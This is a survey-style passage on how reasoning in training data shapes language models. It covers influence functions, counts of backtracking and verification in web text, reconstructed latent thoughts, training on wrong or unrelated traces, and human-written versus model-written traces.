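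Lee and colleagues tested the extreme case of rarity by training a model on arithmetic data that contained no problems that add and then multiply. The model solved all 200 such problems it was tested on, which is good evidence that even a tiny model can combine operations it has learnt separately. But it was accurate only within the range of numbers used in training. A person who understands addition and multiplication can also work with larger numbers, though more slowly and with more mistakes.

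A model can also combine retrieval and procedure in the same trace. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) scores how far memorised patterns account for each token a model writes. On all four tasks tested, when a reasoning step contained a mistake, the highest-scoring tokens were the wrong ones more often than chance would predict. This suggests that a model can follow a sound procedure for several steps and then write a familiar number where the problem requires a different one.

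### Retrieval, learned procedures and human-like reasoning

Each method supports a different inference about how a model reached its answer:

| Method | Evidence of retrieval | Evidence of a learned procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Documents that state the answer rank highest, and they differ from question to question | Documents that show the method have similar influence on many questions |
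| Text matching | A long, unusual passage of the trace appears in the training data | None directly, since a missing match may only mean different wording |
| Tests on rare problems | Success collapses when the problem is rare | Success holds for rare or unseen problems |

The table has no column for human-like reasoning because none of these results would establish it. Adults remember many small sums, so a model that retrieves an answer can be doing what a person does. A model can also learn a procedure quite unlike a human one, as in the helix account of addition.

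Researchers could learn more about human-like reasoning from attribution if they also analyzed models' errors. They could train two small models, one with and one without the documents that explain carrying, and give both the same addition problems. If only the first model made the mistakes that children make when they forget to carry, its procedure would plausibly have come from those explanations. If both models made the same mistakes, the explanations would have had little effect on how the first model adds.

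## Measuring and changing how much reasoning the training data contain

Researchers can use influence functions to trace a model's answer back to the documents behind it, but they can also start from the documents and ask how much reasoning they contain. There may be less than the volume of text suggests, because people mostly publish finished work, which gives their conclusions but little record of how they reached them. For example, a mathematician who tries four approaches and abandons three will usually write up only the fourth.

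The Countdown puzzle shows what gets lost. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, the finished solution is a single line, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. The working behind it might have gone like this:

| Working | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 32 is 8 × 4, so I need an 8 from the other three numbers. | Backward chaining |
| First I'll make something small out of 30 and 25. | Subgoal setting |
| 30 − 25 is 5, and 5 × 3 is 15, which isn't 8. | Verification |
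| Multiplying won't work, so I'll go back to the 5 and add. | Backtracking |

### Four behaviours in web text

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked for these four behaviours in training data. They chose them because they are easy to recognise and differ from reasoning that goes straight from question to answer. They used the language model Qwen-2.5-32B to count each behaviour in 200,000 randomly chosen documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages. Backtracking and verification were rare, even in text selected for its mathematics.

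The count supports the idea that web pages seldom show false starts, but Gandhi and colleagues did not run the same count on transcripts of people solving problems, so there is no human rate to compare it with. Some pages, such as lists of formulas, also give their writers no occasion to backtrack. Even if backtracking is rare, a large dataset can contain enough of it to affect a model. If one page in a thousand contains backtracking, a million pages contain a thousand examples, and the study's experiments suggest that a thousand examples can change a model considerably.

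### Adding the behaviours before reward training

Those experiments began with a difference between two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which at first had similarly low scores on Countdown. After 250 steps of training with the same reward, based almost entirely on whether the answer was correct, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Qwen's scores began to rise around step 30, when its responses became much longer and it verified and backtracked more often. Before this training, Qwen already showed all four behaviours more often than Llama.

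Gandhi and colleagues' explanation is that reward training can only strengthen what a model already writes some of the time. To test it, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve Countdown puzzles using only the behaviours they specified. They fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of these solutions and then repeated the reward training:

| What Llama learnt from first | Countdown score after reward training |
|---|---|
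| Nothing | About 30% |
| Empty traces | About 30–35% |
| Placeholder text as long as the real traces | About 30–35% |
| Traces with all four behaviours | Similar to Qwen's or higher |
| The same kind of traces, all with wrong answers | The same as with right answers |

The placeholder control shows that Llama did not improve merely because it had learnt to write more. The last row shows that the examples did not need to reach the target for Llama to improve. But a failed attempt at Countdown can still contain correct sums and sensible checks, so "wrong" here describes the answer and not necessarily the steps.

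During reward training, verification and backtracking increased in the model that had learnt all four behaviours, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. Later in its own training, Qwen also stopped commenting on its attempts and simply tried one combination after another.

The researchers then changed the pretraining data. They sorted OpenWebMath documents into a set that contained the behaviours and a control set that contained almost none, and had Qwen-2.5-32B rewrite both as questions, thoughts and answers. Each set contained 8.3 million tokens. They trained Llama further on one set or the other before the reward training. Llama matched Qwen's performance on Countdown when trained on the set with the behaviours, but improved only a little when trained on the control set.

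Like the deletion of arithmetic text, this is direct evidence of dependence, but it is less clear what it shows about human text. The paper's main text describes the rewriting as preserving behaviours already in the documents. According to the appendix, however, the instructions for the enriched set told the rewriting model to include the behaviours, and the instructions for the control set did not. Some of the backtracking that helped Llama may therefore have come from Qwen rather than from the original web pages.

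The frequency of a behaviour is also an imperfect guide to how well a model reasons. In *Reasoning Curriculum*, Pang, Kong and colleagues (2025) counted a similar set of behaviours and found subgoal setting in nearly all responses, whatever the training. They also trained Qwen3-4B with and without a stage of reward training on mathematics. On questions about tables, the two versions backtracked at comparable rates, but the version without the mathematics stage scored lower on all three benchmarks (71.3% against 76.6% on one). They suggest that a short round of imitation teaches the surface pattern of a behaviour before the model can use it well.

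### Reconstructing the thought behind a text

If published text leaves out the reasoning, researchers can try to put it back. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat a text X as the compressed result of an unwritten thought Z. An ordinary language model learns only the probability of the text. Theirs learns the probability of the thought and the text together:

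p(Z, X) = p(Z) × p(X | Z).

Suppose a web page says that two consecutive square numbers differ by 35, so the larger one is 324. The unwritten thought might be that n² and (n + 1)² differ by 2n + 1, so n is 17 and the larger square is 18². A generator, q(Z | X), has to infer that thought, Z, from the page, X.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini read each passage of about eight sentences, along with the text before it, and wrote a "thought" containing the missing background and reasoning. The researchers then put the thought before or after the passage at random. The model being trained learns to reason before it writes when the thought comes first, and to infer the reasoning behind a finished text when the thought comes second. Training is otherwise ordinary next-token prediction.

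Ruan and colleagues tested the method on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, using 480 million tokens of mathematical web text. Every version trained on about 8 billion tokens in total, including repeats:

| Training text | MATH (competition problems) | GSM8K (school problems) |
|---|---|---|
| The original text, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| New text from the same source, without repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
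| Paraphrases | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases that include reasoning | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Original text with latent thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, because GPT-4o-mini wrote reasoning for both. The latent thoughts gained another 6 points on MATH and 12.5 on GSM8K. Much of that advantage came from keeping each thought next to the passage it explained. When the researchers mixed the thoughts with unrelated passages, the GSM8K score fell to 20.2%. The larger gap between the first row and the last partly reflects mathematics GPT-4o-mini had already learned.

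To reduce the role of the stronger model, Ruan and colleagues had TinyLlama generate its own thoughts after an initial round of training on GPT-4o-mini's. For each passage it wrote four candidates, and the researchers chose one at random, with probabilities proportional to

weight = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X).

With invented and unrealistically large probabilities, the choice between two thoughts for the page about squares might look like this:

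| Thought | p(Z) | p(X given Z) | q(Z given X) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is 324." | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| "The difference is 2n + 1, so n is 17." | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The first thought predicts the page better, but it is unlikely to come to mind beforehand and easy to write after reading the page. The second would be chosen about 95% of the time. TinyLlama then trained on the chosen thoughts and wrote new ones for the next round. Its MATH scores rose over at least three rounds and stayed well above those of models trained on the original text.

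Two later studies extend the method beyond mathematics. In *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) added thoughts to 150,000 technical texts and 150,000 passages from American court cases. They trained Gemma2-9B on each set, with and without the thoughts, and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. Training on the technical texts raised the model's score from 65.8% to 67.3% without thoughts and 69.1% with them. Training on the legal texts raised it to 66.7% and 68.1%. Thoughts about legal texts also raised the score on science and mathematics questions, from 66.2% to 68.3%. An instruction-trained version of the same Gemma model wrote the thoughts, so the gains can't have come from a much larger teacher model.

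Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, used general web text and measured how well a model predicted further text of the same kind. Ruan and colleagues had found no improvement on that measure with mathematical text. The new study expresses gains as

data efficiency = (original text that ordinary training would need for the same result) / (original text used).

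The researchers trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens. Adding 32 paraphrases of each document gave an efficiency of 1.48. Splitting each document at 32 points and inserting a reason for what came next gave 1.80, equivalent to training on 360 million tokens of original text. But joining the paraphrases of each document into one long document gave 1.64, so about half of the advantage over separate paraphrases was available without inserting any reasons.

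This study again used a stronger model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the generator, so some of the gain could come from the generator's knowledge. The researchers doubt that this explains all of it, because a student model five times larger gained more, even though it had less to learn from the generator.

### Training on wrong or unrelated traces

Llama's success after training on wrong Countdown solutions raises the question of how much the content of a training trace matters. Valmeekam and colleagues found the most extreme answer by training models on 500,000 mazes each. A model trained only on mazes and their correct paths solved 10.0% of new mazes. Adding the correct search log for each maze raised this to 79.9%, and adding a log from an unrelated maze instead raised it to 83.3%. For another kind of maze, with loops and open spaces, models solved 56.2% after training with correct logs and 89.1%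 after training with unrelated ones. The models trained with unrelated logs never produced a valid log.

In a smaller experiment that mixed the two kinds of log, accuracy fell when a small share of the logs came from other mazes, then recovered as that share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. One possible reason is that a model can learn to ignore logs that are always irrelevant, but can't separate the relevant logs from the irrelevant ones when they are mixed. This doesn't explain the rise from 10% to 83%. The unrelated logs may have taught the model how mazes are built, since each was a valid search of some maze, or writing a log may have given the model more computation before it answered.

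Similar results have appeared with ordinary language. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), the position paper from the same group, describes a question-answering experiment in which models learnt better from incorrect traces with correct answers than from correct traces.

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) separated the two stages of training. They took about 6,900 worked solutions from GSM8K and introduced errors that they had seen a model make, such as multiplying instead of dividing. A program then carried each error through to the end of the solution. They varied the type of error, its position and the share of faulty examples, and fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on 361 versions of the data. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts was right.

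Fine-tuning alone gave a score of 43.6% with correct examples and an average of 13.8% when every example was faulty. Examples with sound working but a wrong answer did the most damage, and those with faulty working but the right answer did the least. After reward training, however, the models reached about 60% regardless of the share of faulty examples. The worst version finished 1.8 points below the one that had started from correct solutions.

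The researchers then replaced the worked solutions with three-line examples that showed only the layout. In one, the "sum" of 655 and 115 was 26. After eight such examples and reward training, the model scored 69.3%, compared with 60.7% for the full set of correct solutions and 35.0% for reward training alone. With eight examples that had correct sums, it scored only 60.9%. There is no obvious reason why wrong sums should work better than correct ones, so results from so few examples probably vary a lot from run to run.

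Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches form and reward training teaches function. Their data fit this conclusion, but part of the benefit may come simply from learning the answer format. Their scoring program accepted an answer only if it followed a particular marker, and models that had seen no examples wrote badly formatted traces. Those models solved 80.1% of the problems when given 32 attempts at each, so they could already find most of the answers and mainly needed to produce them reliably in the right format.

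This also helps reconcile the GSM8K study with Gandhi and colleagues' controls, where empty traces gave Llama almost no benefit. In the GSM8K study, "form" means the layout of a response, whereas the useful form in Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown study was a habit of checking and trying again. A model that has learnt only the layout may do well on school problems, which usually have a direct route to the answer, but poorly on Countdown, which requires a search.

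The content of the examples still affects what a model writes. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* compared models trained on school problems with different worked solutions. Some solutions calculated only the quantities needed for the answer, while others calculated every quantity in the problem, in random order. Traces contained no unnecessary calculations 99.9% of the time after training on the first kind, but only 40% of the time after training on the second. Models therefore pick up habits from their training traces even when those habits don't help them reach the answer. In the same study, the share of correct answers with invalid traces rose with problem length, from 0.5% for problems with 15 operations to 31.6% for problems with 23.

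### Human-written and model-written traces

Carefully checked human solutions may not be the best training data. *Shape of Thought* (2025) compared three kinds of mathematical reasoning traces: correct ones written by people, model-written ones that reached the right answer, and model-written ones that reached the wrong answer. Training on the model-written traces with wrong answers could improve a model more than training on the human solutions. The paper proposes that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own output. The finding that human solutions became more useful after a model paraphrased them supports this.

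*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports a similar difference. Twenty long traces of the kind that reasoning models write were enough to make the base model Qwen2.5-32B reason at length. Human-written solutions were not, even after several rounds of revision. But solutions written and edited by models without special training in reasoning failed too, so human authorship can't fully explain the failure.

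*TraceForge* (2026), a company's description of its own data service, makes the most recent claim. The service takes another model's answers and writes new traces for them in the style of the Qwen family. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters learnt programming better from these traces than from the original ones by Claude Fable 5, although the answers were the same. The company suspects that the familiar style made the reasoning easier to learn. Familiarity seems an incomplete explanation, because training on the traces and answers of Qwen3.8-Max, a much stronger member of the same family, gave scores 21 and 35 points lower on the two tests. The result needs independent confirmation because the company has a commercial interest in it.

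These comparisons are fair tests of which available data work best, but they don't separate the effect of who wrote the reasoning from the effect of how polished it is. The human solutions are finished work, correct and carefully checked, while the long model traces include exploration and second thoughts. A comparison of human and model reasoning would need to match people's rough working with the model traces, or polished model solutions with the human ones. Readability may not affect the outcome at all. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) argues from a theoretical analysis that useful training traces need the right statistical structure but don't have to make sense to people.

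### Whether the added reasoning is human

Adding reasoning to the training data can clearly improve a model, but latent-thought methods offer little evidence on whether it also makes the model reason more like a person. In these methods, the generator sees the finished passage and writes reasoning that leads to it. In one of Ishibashi and colleagues' examples, a court agrees to remove commercial information from a published decision. The reconstructed thought contains a question about what kind of information is involved, then an "Aha!" and the realization that releasing it would help competitors. The court's text already gives that reason and states that all three parties had agreed on what to remove, so the judge may not have had to discover anything.

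Ishibashi and colleagues list expressions such as "Hmm" and "Aha!" as signs of a human-like thinking style, but they do not compare the reconstructed thoughts with anything the original writers drafted or said. Ruan and colleagues describe GPT-4o-mini's thoughts as a stand-in for the real human ones. In later rounds, they select thoughts partly for how well they predict the text, and a thought can predict the text well even if it never occurred to the writer.

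There is more reason to consider the four behaviours humanlike, since people do check their work and abandon failed attempts. But Gandhi and colleagues did not compare their models with people playing Countdown. Their reward training weakened two of the four behaviours because the other two were more useful in that game. Such training reinforces whatever earns the reward, whether or not people would do the same. A model could also backtrack much more often than any person.

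Testing the link to human reasoning requires records of how people reason as they work. Forum threads and successive drafts preserve some of this reasoning, but think-aloud transcripts come closest to a full record. Li and colleagues collected 1,346 transcripts with a median length of 326 words, which makes roughly 440,000 words in total if the mean is close to the median. The chemistry study by Borchers and colleagues adds only 630 utterances. Psych-201 is far larger, but it records people's responses in experiments, mostly without the thinking behind them.

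Half a million words is very little for pretraining, but Gandhi and colleagues changed Llama's behaviour with 1,000 examples. Researchers could fine-tune one model on human transcripts and another on model-written traces of the same problems, matched for length and for the four behaviours. They could then give both models the same reward training. People solved only 38% of the problems in Li and colleagues' study, but the Countdown results suggest that transcripts with wrong answers may still be useful. If the model trained on transcripts then made more human-like errors on new problems, the human content of the data would have had an effect beyond that of the four behaviours.
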